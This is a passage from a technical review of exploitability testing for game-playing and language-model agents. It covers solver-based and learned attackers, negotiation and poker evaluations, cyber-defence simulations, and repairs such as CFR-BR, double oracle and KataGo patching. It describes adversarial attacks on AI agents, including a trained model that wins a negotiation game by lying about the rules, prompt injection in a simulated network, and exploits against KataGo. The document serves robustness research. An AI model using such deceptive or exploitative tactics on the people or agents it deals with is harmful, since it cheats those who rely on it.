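The comparison favoured the regret-matching attacker because it started from DORA's own networks and could read DORA's policy. The attacker applied regret matching to one turn at a time and relied on its value network for the rest of the game, so it didn't run CFR over the game tree.

Regret matching probably explains little of the difference. Against a known policy in a single turn, it converges on the listed order with the highest expected value, which the program could have found by comparing the options directly. The advantage more likely came from reading the policy, looking a turn ahead and searching for good orders to add to the list. A tester with query access could combine all three with reinforcement learning.

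### The case for solvers

If the tester can read an agent's policy and the game is small enough to search completely, an exact best response will find the policy's full worst-case loss. A learned attacker can miss part of that loss, even in a tiny game. The 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability* tested its search-based attacker against a random player in Leduc poker. The attacker found 99.6% of the worst-case loss when it stored its estimates in a table, but only 85.9% when it used a neural network.

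Attackers trained with plain PPO can do much worse. *NashDreamer* reports a test in which researchers trained ten PPO attackers against each of ten agents for a 13-card version of Goofspiel. For two of the agents, the attackers did worse on average than a copy of the agent would have done. A tester can always use such a copy as an attacker, so a result below that level means the training failed. A result slightly above that level could also be far from the worst case, and the tester could not tell.

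A reinforcement-learning attacker is especially likely to miss weaknesses that give no early reward. Suppose an agent loses only if the attacker makes ten exact moves, with four choices each time and no reward until the end. An attacker that starts by playing at random will succeed about once in a million games ($4^{10}$), and until then it has no reward to learn from. An exhaustive search must also examine about a million lines of play, so it doesn't necessarily take less computation, but it is certain to find the winning line and can prove that the agent has no worse weakness.

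Real games contain similar situations. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a Diplomacy position in which France is strong unless Austria chooses one of exactly two sets of orders. A tester choosing orders at random would find one of them about once in a million attempts, and would need around three million attempts for a 95% chance of finding either. The trained chess attacker in an earlier section failed for the same reason.

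### The case for learned attackers

The solver's guarantee depends on searching the whole game, which is impossible for most agents that people want to test. An abstraction limits the guarantee to the simplified game. Sampling part of the tree doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a version of CFR that follows single plays of the game can miss the ten moves in the example above for just as long as PPO.

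A learned attacker needs no list of states and can work directly with a camera image or the joint positions of a robot. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no formal guarantee, but it can test agents in complex settings and will improve as reinforcement learning does. The computing time also depends less on the size of the game. In the takeover auction, the time CFR took to reach an exploitability of 0.05 rose sharply when the auction went from one round to two, then levelled off. PPO's time stayed roughly the same regardless of the number of rounds.

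Testers can also make an attacker more likely to find a delayed reward. Training against weaker versions of the agent first, as in the KataGo attack, gives the attacker some early wins. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) instead adds a bonus for exploration. One version rewards the attacker for reaching a wide range of situations, and another for behaving differently from its past policies. The paper warns that late in training, these bonuses may distract the attacker from beating the agent.

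Slow agents are a problem for both approaches. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) trained its attacker against a fast imitation of the program SearchBot. The measured loss was a lower bound on the imitation's exploitability, but the paper notes that SearchBot itself was almost certainly less exploitable.

An exact test is the better choice where it is feasible. In a larger game, it is more practical to start with a learned attacker, preferably one that uses search if the tester can query the agent's policy. To check how much the attacker misses, the tester can train it the same way on a reduced version of the game and compare its result with the exact answer. This can expose a bad training method, but an attacker that does well in the small game may still miss a rare weakness in the full one.

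## Can the method be applied to language-model agents and other deployed systems?

To test a deployed agent, the tester has to define who moves, what each player sees and who wins, because there are no set rules as there are in a game.

### Turning a deployment into a game

Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to sell second-hand machines and gives it a secret reserve price, the lowest price it may accept. A tester wants to know how much a clever buyer could gain. The table lists what the tester must supply.

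| Part of the game | In this example | What the choice rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Players | The selling agent and one buyer | Judgement, because real buyers might work together |
| Chance events | The reserve is \$4,000 or \$8,000, with equal probability | Company records, or judgement if there are none |
| Observations | Both see the conversation, but only the agent sees the reserve | Mostly the system's design |
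| Legal actions | Two possible offers, an acceptance and two kinds of refusal | Judgement |
| Payoffs | The buyer's saving | Judgement |
| Interface | A program that repeats a conversation and sorts the agent's replies | Measurement, plus judgement about how to sort them |

The machine is worth \$12,000 to the buyer, who can make up to two offers, each of \$6,000 or \$8,500. The agent always accepts \$8,500. It refuses a first offer of \$6,000 whatever its reserve, but accepts \$6,000 as a final offer if its reserve is \$4,000. Its refusals are either soft ("I had hoped for more") or firm ("That is below our minimum"). Soft refusals make up 90% of its refusals when the reserve is low and 10% when it is high.

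The two reserves are equally likely, so a soft refusal means a 90% chance that the reserve is low. Repeating the \$6,000 offer then saves the buyer $0.9 \times 6{,}000 = 5{,}400$ dollars on average, while offering \$8,500 saves a certain \$3,500. After a firm refusal, repeating the low offer would save only \$600 on average, so the buyer should offer \$8,500. In the next table, the company's profit is the price minus the reserve.

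| Buyer's strategy | Buyer's average saving | Company's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the wording and offer \$8,500 | \$3,500 | \$2,500 |
| Offer \$6,000, then repeat it after a soft refusal or raise it after a firm one | \$4,450 | \$1,350 |

A tester who recorded every refusal as the same action would miss this attack. Real replies vary far more than these two do, and nobody can list them all, so a tester is most likely to hide a weakness by accident when choosing the list of actions.

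The payoffs also affect which attack the test finds. If the tester scored the attacker by the company's lost profit, the worst buyer would never buy, and no selling policy could prevent that. Scoring the attacker by the buyer's saving avoids this but misses buyers who want to cause harm at their own expense.

If the model's weights are public, a program can read the probability the model gives each legal action. If the model returns only text, the tester has to repeat each conversation and count the kinds of reply, which takes several hundred repetitions for a precise estimate. The model's instructions, memory, tools and sampling settings must stay the same, because changing any of them can change the policy. After computing an attack, the tester has to try it on the real agent in ordinary language, because the simplified game may have left out something that makes the attack fail.

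In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) turned three kinds of dialogue (scheduling meetings, trading fruit and debating) into games in this way. They defined players, strategies and payoffs so that an equilibrium solver could guide what a language model said. The guided models were less exploitable than unguided ones and earned higher rewards. An exploitability figure covers only the strategies in the modelled game, so it can't rule out an attack that uses other wording.

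### Language models scored at every decision

Small games avoid most of these judgements because their rules are already complete. Kingston and colleagues tested three open-weight language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo). The models played Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel, Liar's Dice with one die each, and dark hex on a 2 × 2 board. Each model faced four opponents. The first always bet, the second was a frozen reinforcement-learning agent, the third played a CFR+ equilibrium, and the fourth chose best responses assuming the model played that equilibrium. In Goofspiel and dark hex, the fourth opponent used only a fixed fallback policy.

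In the main experiment, the models had no memory of earlier hands and ran at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always gives its most likely reply. They made nearly 1.2 million decisions. After each one, a separate prompt asked the model how likely it thought each of the opponent's possible hidden states was. Kingston and colleagues compared this stated belief $\hat b$ with the equilibrium posterior $\mu$, which is the correct belief if the opponent plays the CFR+ policy. They measured the gap by total variation distance:

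$$\text{TVD}(\hat b, \mu) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |\hat b(x) - \mu(x)|$$

The distance is 0 if the two beliefs match and 1 if they have no possibilities in common. For example, suppose a player in Kuhn poker holds a queen, checks and faces a bet. At equilibrium, the opponent holds a king three quarters of the time. If the player thinks a king and a jack are equally likely, the distance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25$.

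The models' average distances were between 0.250 and 0.288. The table compares them with two simple alternatives, with ranges covering the three models.

| Belief | All decisions | After the first decision in a hand |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.250–0.288 | 0.420–0.428 |
| Every possibility equally likely | 0.342–0.353 | 0.450–0.511 |
| Correct at the first decision, then never updated | 0.167–0.180 | 0.417–0.491 |

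A player who never updated its belief would have scored better overall than any of the models, partly because the starting belief is often easy to state and many hands include only one decision. Later in a hand, when the opponent's actions should have changed the belief, the models did about as well as a player who ignored those actions.

Their actions were also only weakly related to their stated beliefs. Depending on the model, between 39% and 53% of choices were best responses to the belief the model had just stated, compared with about 37% for random choices. Kingston and colleagues point out that the belief prompt assumed an unexploitable opponent, while the action prompt did not. This difference may partly explain the mismatch.

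The language models sometimes chose the same action regardless of their cards or the earlier play. Kingston and colleagues tested for this in 60 combinations of model, game and opponent by checking whether the model's action changed between situations with the same legal options. In 38 combinations, the model saw enough different situations to tell, and the CFR+ policy's most likely action varied. Among those 38, the model's action never responded to the situation in ten, sometimes did in 20, and always did in eight. Of the ten, five involved OLMo (four in Kuhn poker and one in Leduc), four involved Mistral (against all four opponents in Leduc), and one involved Qwen in Goofspiel.

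Giving the models a memory, made up of a summary of past results and a transcript of recent hands, usually made their play more varied. The share of OLMo's decisions in Kuhn poker that followed a constant action fell from 100% to 29%, and Mistral's share in Leduc fell from 100% to 17%. Across all the models and games, memory reduced this share in nine of the 13 cases where a reduction was possible. But the models' stated beliefs moved 0.05 to 0.07 further from the equilibrium posterior. Kingston and colleagues did not test whether a longer prompt with no useful history would have had the same effect on the actions.

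Temperature mattered even more. Raising it from 0 to 0.2 reduced the number of combinations with a completely constant action, including those where the CFR+ policy's own action was constant, from 16 of 46 to five of 50. OLMo's constant play in Kuhn poker disappeared, but the distance between stated and equilibrium beliefs hardly changed. An earlier version of the prompts had also produced a different pattern, in which Mistral's play in Kuhn poker was constant and OLMo's mostly was not. Reports of a weakness in a language model therefore need to give the prompt and the temperature as well as the model's name.

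### Why these scores are not exploitability

Kingston and colleagues measured how far the models were from one equilibrium and how consistent they were. They did not compute the opponent that would win the most from each model, and models with the same score can lose very different amounts to such an opponent. For example, one player acting second in Kuhn poker might fold to every bet and another might call every bet, with neither ever betting after a check. Both ignore their cards, so both would get the maximum score for constant play. An attacker can win 1 chip per hand from the first player by always betting. It can win at most a third of a chip per hand from the second, by betting its kings and checking its jacks.

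Measuring distance from equilibrium can also make play look worse than it is, because several actions may be equally good. Kingston and colleagues checked how often the value of the model's action was within 0.01 of the best action's value, assuming both sides played the CFR+ policy from then on. This was true of 80% of decisions in Kuhn poker, 87% in Leduc, and between 51% and 65% in the other three games. OLMo's figure in Kuhn poker was 83%, even though its action never varied.

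That check can also miss weaknesses, because it assumes the opponent won't adapt. For instance, folding every queen cost the Kuhn agent from the earlier sections nothing against an equilibrium player, but it cost a sixth of a chip per hand against a best response.

An exact test of these models would have been practical. The five games have 25,820 information sets across both seats. At temperature 0 and without memory, querying a model once at each information set would reveal its whole policy, and a best-response program could then compute its worst-case opponent. The main experiment used about 15 times that many decisions per model.

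### Matches against a strong poker program

Evaluations of larger language models have mostly relied on matches. The *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost et al., 2026) has models play no-limit hold'em against a near-equilibrium program and uses AIVAT to remove much of the luck from the results. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses the same opponent to test whether expert advice improves the models' play. Its program describes the current situation, retrieves advice that human experts wrote for it, and limits the model to reasonable actions. The table shows the models' winnings in mbb/h.

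| Model | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (XHigh) | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |

With PokerSkill, all three models lost less to GTO Wizard than the 194 mbb/h lost by the older program Slumbot. Li and colleagues describe the models' play as expert-level.

Each loss is an estimated lower bound on the agent's worst-case loss, but the bound may be very loose because GTO Wizard doesn't try to exploit particular opponents. One version of Slumbot lost about nine times as much to the depth-limited attacker described earlier as Slumbot lost to GTO Wizard. The match results don't show whether a language model with PokerSkill has a similar weakness. An attacker could use the published rules to find obvious places to look for one, such as bets just above or below the 46 thresholds at which the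 advice changes.

Some of the models' mistakes come more from misreading the cards than from poor strategy. In one benchmark hand, Claude Opus 4.6 said it held a king and a queen that had missed the board completely, when it actually held a four and two more fours were on the table. An attacker would benefit from knowing which situations cause such misreadings. A standard poker abstraction might group those situations with others that the model reads correctly, because the difference may lie in how the prompt presents the cards rather than in their value.

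Lin and co-authors (2026) examined the gap between a model's written reasoning and its actions. Kingston and colleagues report that Lin's team measured how many chips the models won or lost against reinforcement-learning agents, CFR+ and Deep CFR, and had another language model judge whether each action matched the written reasoning. Lin and co-authors also gave a model access to a solver in limit hold'em. Strong results from a model using a solver would reflect the solver's policy more than the model's own judgement.

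### Attackers trained against a frozen agent

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Each player holds a private set of digits. Players take turns to bid on how often a digit appears across all the hands, or challenge the latest bid. Solly learned by self-play with reinforcement learning. Dewey and colleagues then froze it and trained attackers against it with a deep Q-network, a standard method that learns the value of each action. The table shows results for two players with three digits each, chosen from 1 to 3.

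| Opponent | Hands | Share won by Solly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% |
| o3 | 1,000 | 55% |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% |
| Trained attacker | 1,000 | 44% |

The attacker beat Solly by about as much as Solly beat o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Solly played only 100 hands against humans, too few to tell which was better. In a three-player game, Dewey and colleagues trained an attacker against two copies of Solly. It won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly, but only 0.25 against later ones. A larger network did no better, though they still treat these results as lower bounds on how much an attacker could win.

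GPT-4.1 and o3 only played matches against Solly, which is not a language model. Both generally bid according to the probabilities, as if nobody was bluffing. An attacker trained against them might well win more than Solly did, because Solly wasn't trained specifically to exploit them.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained attackers against language models. In their negotiation game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, then says how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. Two players average 50 points each per round if they are honest and give all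 the coins to whoever values them more, but only 27.5 if both always ask for everything.

The tested agent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, set to use little reasoning. The attacker was a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its own reward. After about 50 training steps, it began to win points that would otherwise have gone to the larger model. One tactic was to lie about the rules. For example, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would write that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. Piche and colleagues repeated the training three times, and found a similar pattern in a single run against GPT-5 nano.

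A solver might never have found this attack, because a tester would have had to list the possible messages for it. The list would probably have included true and false statements about a player's hand, but might not have included a false statement about which hand wins. The trained attacker could write anything, so it was not limited to messages a tester had thought of.

Piche and colleagues also trained attackers against their own agent, which had been trained to cooperate and to punish greedy opponents. The attackers learned to cooperate with it instead of exploiting it. However, they were trained to increase their own reward, so the test could miss opponents that damage the agent without profiting. In another experiment, the same kind of agent scored 26.2 points per round against greedy opponents, compared with 41.6 against itself. The greedy opponents earned only 30.0, so an attacker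 trained only to increase its own reward had no reason to play like them.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind, exact or trained, on a current frontier model. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano both date from 2025, and both were run at low reasoning effort. An exact test in a small game would be affordable even through an interface that returns only text, since Leduc poker needs about 111,000 samples by the earlier estimate. Such a test would not show whether the same model can be talked out of money in a real negotiation.

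Testers of negotiating agents also use hand-written opponents. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against a seller who begs for a quick deal. A 30-billion-parameter buyer trained for negotiation scored 0.695 against this seller, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.380. Training also reduced how often the smaller model exceeded its price limit, from 7.8% to 0.2%. This is useful evidence about one kind of pressure, but the seller can't adapt to the buyer's weaknesses as a trained attacker would.

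### Using a language model to simplify the game

Language models can also help the tester build the game. As the negotiation example showed, grouping situations badly can hide a weakness. Most existing grouping methods need a way to calculate how strong each situation is, and while poker has hand-strength calculators, most deployments have nothing comparable.

In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) gave a language model only a written description of a game and asked it for features that matter strategically. One feature for poker was how close a hand is to the best possible hand. The model defined what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 meant for each feature, then scored the private hands in batches. An ordinary clustering program grouped hands with similar scores, and CFR solved the resulting smaller game.

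Li and Huang tested the strategies in two published no-limit hold'em endgames from Libratus, each with one public card still to come. They computed an exact best response in the full endgame, where the attacker could tell all the hands apart. With 100 groups, exploitability was up to 62% lower than with groups based on average hand strength. The improvement depended on a frontier language model.

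Since a language model's training data may include a great deal about poker, Li and Huang also invented a game that could not have been in it. In ROVER Trials, players bet on whose vehicle will travel further, and they learn the terrain only between the two rounds of betting. A vehicle may be ordinary on four types of terrain but excellent on the fifth, so its average performance is a poor guide to how to bet. The language model's groups led to lower exploitability than a simple ranking of the vehicles, however many groups the solver used.

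These best responses attack the solver's strategy, not the language model's own play. A tester could use the method to group reserve prices or types of customer in a new deployment. It groups private information, not messages, so it would not have solved the problem of the soft and firm refusals.

### Simulated cyber defence

Computer security fits the two-player format better than most deployments, because an intruder and a defender act on the same network and each sees only part of what the other does. In *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, McDonald (2023) trained both sides in CybORG, a simulator for cyber defence. The intruder has 12 turns to take over a network of five machines, while the defender cleans or restores them. Restoring a machine gives the intruder a point, so the defender can't do it all the time.

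Both the intruder and the defender have to randomise. Once the intruder has broken into the main server, it can gain points by taking full control. But if the defender restores the server in the same turn, the attempt fails and the intruder loses its access. An intruder that always tries to take control is easy to stop, but a defender that always restores the server is also easy to beat, because the intruder can just break in again.

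McDonald trained 100 generations of intruders and defenders by fictitious play, using PPO to produce each new policy. For the final worst-case test, McDonald froze the best defender, trained four new intruders against it, and kept the best one. McDonald used the same procedure to train new defenders against the best intruder. The table shows the intruder's average score over 1,000 games.

| | Best intruder from fictitious play | Intruder trained against the frozen defender |
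|---|---|---|
| Best defender from fictitious play | 4.79 | 5.38 |
| Defender trained against the frozen intruder | 4.02 | 4.98 |

During training, the new intruder scored 5.36 against the frozen defender. The most damaging intruder from the earlier generations had scored 5.39, so the new one did no more damage despite being trained specifically against that defender. McDonald describes the new score as 0.03 higher, but these figures make it 0.03 lower. McDonald concludes that the policies accurately approximate optimal play.

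The table gives reason for doubt. The new intruder gained 0.59 points by exploiting the frozen defender, and the new defender saved 0.77 by exploiting the frozen intruder. The total of 1.36 is an estimated lower bound on NashConv, which would be zero at equilibrium. It is more than a quarter of the usual score. McDonald's own measure of exploitability did not show this because it compared each policy with the best one found so far, which scored zero by definition. The agents saw only a summary of earlier play, and this limited memory may explain part of the gap.

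The attack is also specific to the simulator. The simulator's defender always acts first within a turn, so an intruder can benefit from breaking into a server it already controls, in case the defender has just restored it. Both sides exploit knowing that the game ends after turn 12. McDonald says that agents trained in this environment could not help with any real-world task. The test still helped find unrealistic features that the simulator's developers should fix first.

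Other cyber-defence evaluations use opponents supplied by the organisers. In *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) analysed the entries to CAGE Challenge 2, a competition to defend a simulated network, and found that a defender's strategy varied with the intruder it faced. A good score against the supplied intruders may therefore be a poor guide to how the defender would respond to a new one.

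Larger studies compute attackers repeatedly during training. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) considers a defender who must choose which security alerts to investigate. It uses the double oracle approach described earlier and trains each new attacker by reinforcement learning against the defender's current mixture of policies.

The best responses in such games are only approximate. In *CyGym* (2025), a player can act on any subset of the devices in a network, so 20 devices give more than a million possibilities. The program therefore uses a learned value function to search for a good combination. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) also approximates best responses, using deep reinforcement learning, because computing even one best response exactly is intractable.

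Simulation time is another limit. To solve the game between existing policies, a tester has to play every attacker against every defender many times, so 50 of each would require 2,500 sets of simulations. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a method that simulates only the pairs likely to affect the equilibrium and predicts the other results with a learned model.

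They also prove that errors in the other pairs do little harm. Let $D_{ij}$ be the defender's true payoff when its policy $i$ meets attacker $j$, and $\hat D_{ij}$ the estimate. If the attacker's equilibrium mixture in the estimated game uses policy $j$ with probability $\hat q_j$, the defender's possible gain from switching to another policy in the pool is at most

$$2 \max_i \sum_j |\hat D_{ij} - D_{ij}|\,\hat q_j$$

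plus any error from the solver. Suppose the estimates are wrong by at most 0.01 for the attackers in the mixture, but by 0.4 for an attacker that it never uses. The older bound, which depends on the largest error anywhere, would allow a gain of 0.8. The new one allows only 0.02.

Lanier and colleagues applied the method to *CyGym* and to a new game in which the machines on the network are language-model agents. An attacker can take over these agents by prompt injection, hiding instructions in the material they read. With very few simulations, the method found less exploitable policies than the alternatives did. But exploitability here means the most that either side could gain by switching to another policy already in the pool, so a new kind of prompt injection would not count until somebody added it. The language models are also part of the network that the two sides fight over, so the result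 doesn't show how exploitable any particular model is.

### Choosing test cases for racing agents

Regret minimisation can also help developers choose which tests to run. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, used it to choose opponents for agents that play the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They had 46 policies, 43 trained with reinforcement learning and three built into the game. Racing every new policy against all 46 would take a long time, so they looked for a few opponents that would give nearly the same ranking.

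They treated the choice as a zero-sum game. One player selects a small set of test cases and gives each a weight. The other picks the policy for which this short test is most misleading, and also picks how much each case should count in the full test. If $A_{ij}$ is the result of policy $j$ in test case $i$, the second player tries to maximise the error

$$\left| \sum_i \hat\sigma_i A_{ij} - \sum_i \sigma_i A_{ij} \right|$$

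where $\hat\sigma_i$ are the weights in the short test and $\sigma_i$ those in the full one. The first player adjusts its weights with regret matching+, the update rule from CFR+. Instead of preparing only for the single worst case, Morrill and colleagues minimised the average error over the worst 1% of combinations.

Testing against two opponents was enough to identify the same top three policies as testing against all 46. The method chose the same pair in 90 of 100 runs with different policies held out. One opponent won about half its races, so it separated policies of middling strength. The other was weaker and lost to the best policies almost every time, but it helped to distinguish the worst policies from the rest. When Morrill and colleagues also penalised collisions, the short tests became less accurate, and their method did no better than simpler methods.

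The adversary in this game targets the test rather than the driver. It chooses among existing policies and never learns to race, so Morrill and colleagues did not compute an attacker against any fixed agent. Neither the full test nor the short one can reveal a weakness that none of the 46 opponents exposes. The researchers suggest generating new test cases in future work.

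## Can the exploits be used to repair the agent?

With a computed attacker, a developer can see the games the agent loses as well as the size of the loss. If the attacker is an exact best response, the developer can check each of its decisions to find where its winnings come from. In the Kuhn poker example, the developer could rewrite the rule that made the agent fold every queen to a bet, or train the agent on hands played against the attacker.

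But a repair aimed at one attacker can create a weakness that the next one can exploit. For example, retraining made the Kuhn agent alternate between folding every queen and calling with every queen. CFR-BR avoids this cycle by computing a new worst-case opponent at every step of training, and double oracle avoids it by keeping all the earlier attackers.

### A worst-case opponent at every step

When CFR solves a simplified version of poker, both players use the same abstraction, or grouping of hands, so each learns to resist only opponents who group hands that way. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, let the opponent tell all hands apart while the learner still had to use the abstraction. The learner's equilibrium strategy in this game is by definition the least exploitable strategy possible within that abstraction.

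Running CFR for both sides of the lopsided game would take 140 terabytes for the opponent alone in limit hold'em. CFR-BR avoids this by replacing the opponent with a best response. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The program computes the opponent's best response, in the full game, to the learner's current strategy.
2. It calculates the learner's regrets against that opponent and updates the learner with the ordinary CFR rule.
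3. It discards the best response.

The usual proof that CFR converges needs both players to have low regret. A best response already earns as much as possible in every iteration, so no fixed alternative could have earned more in total:

$$R_2^T = \max_{\sigma_2} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_2(\sigma_1^t, \sigma_2) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{\sigma_2'} u_2(\sigma_1^t, \sigma_2') \le 0$$

If the learner's average regret is $e$, a worst-case opponent can win at most $e$ more against the learner's average strategy than against the best strategy in the abstraction.

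The learner's latest strategy is usually good too. Because the opponent always plays a best response, the learner earns no more in any iteration than the most that any strategy in the abstraction can guarantee. Its average earnings are at most $e$ below that guarantee, so at most one iteration in ten can fall short by more than $10e$. A program that stops at a random iteration can therefore keep the latest strategy without storing the average, which halves the memory the learner needs.

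An exact best response in limit hold'em takes 76 processor-days, too long to repeat at every iteration. In the version that Johanson and colleagues found most efficient, the opponent learns by CFR in the first two betting rounds. For the last two, the program draws one set of public cards at random and computes a best response for those cards only. The opponent then needs about 1 gigabyte of memory on a 48-core computer. Only the average strategy is guaranteed to converge in this version, but the latest strategy also did well in tests.

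The table compares the exploitability of the two methods in the full game, in mbb/h.

| Game and abstraction | Information sets in the abstraction | Plain CFR | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round hold'em, 5 buckets | 1,790 | 144 | 81 |
| Two-round hold'em, 570 buckets | 41,000 | 103 | 25 |
| Limit hold'em, 10 buckets | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| Limit hold'em, 9,000 buckets | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
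| Limit hold'em, Hyperborean 2011's abstraction | 5.8 billion | 104 | 41 |

In the two-round game, Johanson and colleagues could also run CFR against an opponent that saw every hand. This method reached the same exploitability as CFR-BR, which suggests that CFR-BR had got as low as each abstraction allowed. Stopping plain CFR before it overfitted would have helped much less, since its lowest exploitability during the runs was 277 mbb/h with 10 buckets and 241 mbb/h with 9,000.

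CFR-BR did fairly well even with a very coarse abstraction of two buckets. It produced a strategy small enough to fit on a floppy disk and exploitable for 218 mbb/h, which made it less exploitable than five of the seven 2010 competition programs in the earlier table.

The CFR-BR strategies did worse in matches, however, so a developer who judged the repair by match results would have rejected it. They lost to the plain CFR strategies from the same abstractions by 24 to 26 mbb/h with 10 buckets and by 17 to 19 with 9,000. Against Hyperborean 2011, plain CFR lost 28 mbb/h and CFR-BR lost 40 with 10 buckets, and they lost 7.5 and 18 with 9,000. Plain CFR approaches an equilibrium of the simplified game, so no strategy within that game can beat it by much. CFR-BR gives up some of this protection to guard against attackers that can tell more hands apart.

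### Adding best responses to a pool

Double oracle can start from existing policies. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced it with the example of a robot that plans a path while an adversary places sensors. Each round solves a small game between the two sides' pools of policies, then adds to each pool that side's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture.

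In the Kuhn example, suppose again that retraining changes only how often the agent calls a bet when holding a queen. After the first attack and repair, the pools contain two versions of the agent and two attackers. The table shows the attacker's winnings in chips per hand.

| Attacker | Agent folds every queen | Agent calls with every queen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets jacks, checks kings | 1/9 | −7/18 |
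| Bets kings, checks jacks | −1/9 | 1/18 |

The agent's best mixture uses the calling version a third of the time. Both attackers then average −1/18, which is the game's value for the first player, so the repair is complete.

Double oracle always finishes in a finite game. If both best responses are already in the pools, neither side can gain by switching, so the mixtures are an equilibrium. Otherwise at least one pool grows, which can't continue forever because there are only finitely many policies that don't randomise. But the program may have to add all of them, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

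*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows how slow this can be. In one game, two players each choose a number, and the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. In equilibrium, both choose the largest number allowed. But because winning by exactly one scores double, the best response never exceeds the largest number in the pools by more than one. If the players choose their numbers through 30 yes-or-no decisions, there are about a billion numbers, and from a random start the program has to go through a large share of them.

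This worst case may be rare. Zhang and Sandholm note that double oracle typically needs only tens or hundreds of iterations, even in games with too many states to list. Their bounds for games written as trees, the form used for poker, also assume that the program breaks ties in the least helpful way. Some variants guarantee that the number of iterations grows only polynomially with the size of the tree.

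In large games, each iteration takes a lot of computation. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact best response with a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. Their method, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), plays the policies in the pools against each other to estimate the payoffs, chooses a mixture for each side, and trains new policies against those mixtures. Regret matching is one of the rules they used to choose the mixtures.

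Each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) adds that this training needs a lot of data and may not produce a good response. If it doesn't, the loop can stop improving while the agent still has serious weaknesses. The equilibrium mixtures may also never lead to some parts of the game, so the new policies get no practice there. Lanctot and colleagues reduce this problem by giving every policy in the pool a minimum probability.

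PSRO did poorly in the large comparison of training methods described earlier. With several of its settings, it found an equilibrium in some runs of the ordinary version of dark hex but not in others. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original version of PSRO, for 10 million steps, and say that later variants or longer training might do better.

### Patching one exploit at a time

The longest series of attacks and repairs on a single strong agent involves KataGo, a Go program. After Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early, their first attacker lost all 1,000 games against it. KataGo's weakness to the second attack, which captures a large ring of its stones, has been much harder to remove.

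In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which this attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

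In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was Wu's continuing use of positions from known attacks. For the second, they repaired the 2022 version of KataGo nine times, following each repair with a new attack. During each repair, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the convolutional design was causing the weakness.

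The table shows the results for attackers trained against each repaired agent. The last column compares the computation used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the computation used to train the agent.

| Defence | Positions the agent searches per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% | 6% |
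| Known positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of repair, attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of repair, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All but the first of these attackers used the ring attack. The first used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. After Wu added positions from the two December attackers to the training data, the trick stopped working and the other attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. Results against old attackers alone would have made the repair look almost complete, but another attacker won 75% of games against the resulting May 2024 version with the same amount of search.

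The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the nine-round agent searched 4,096 positions, and Tseng and colleagues needed more computation to find attacks that worked against deeper search. However, after the nine rounds, the repaired agent lost 66% of games to the unrepaired version it had started from.

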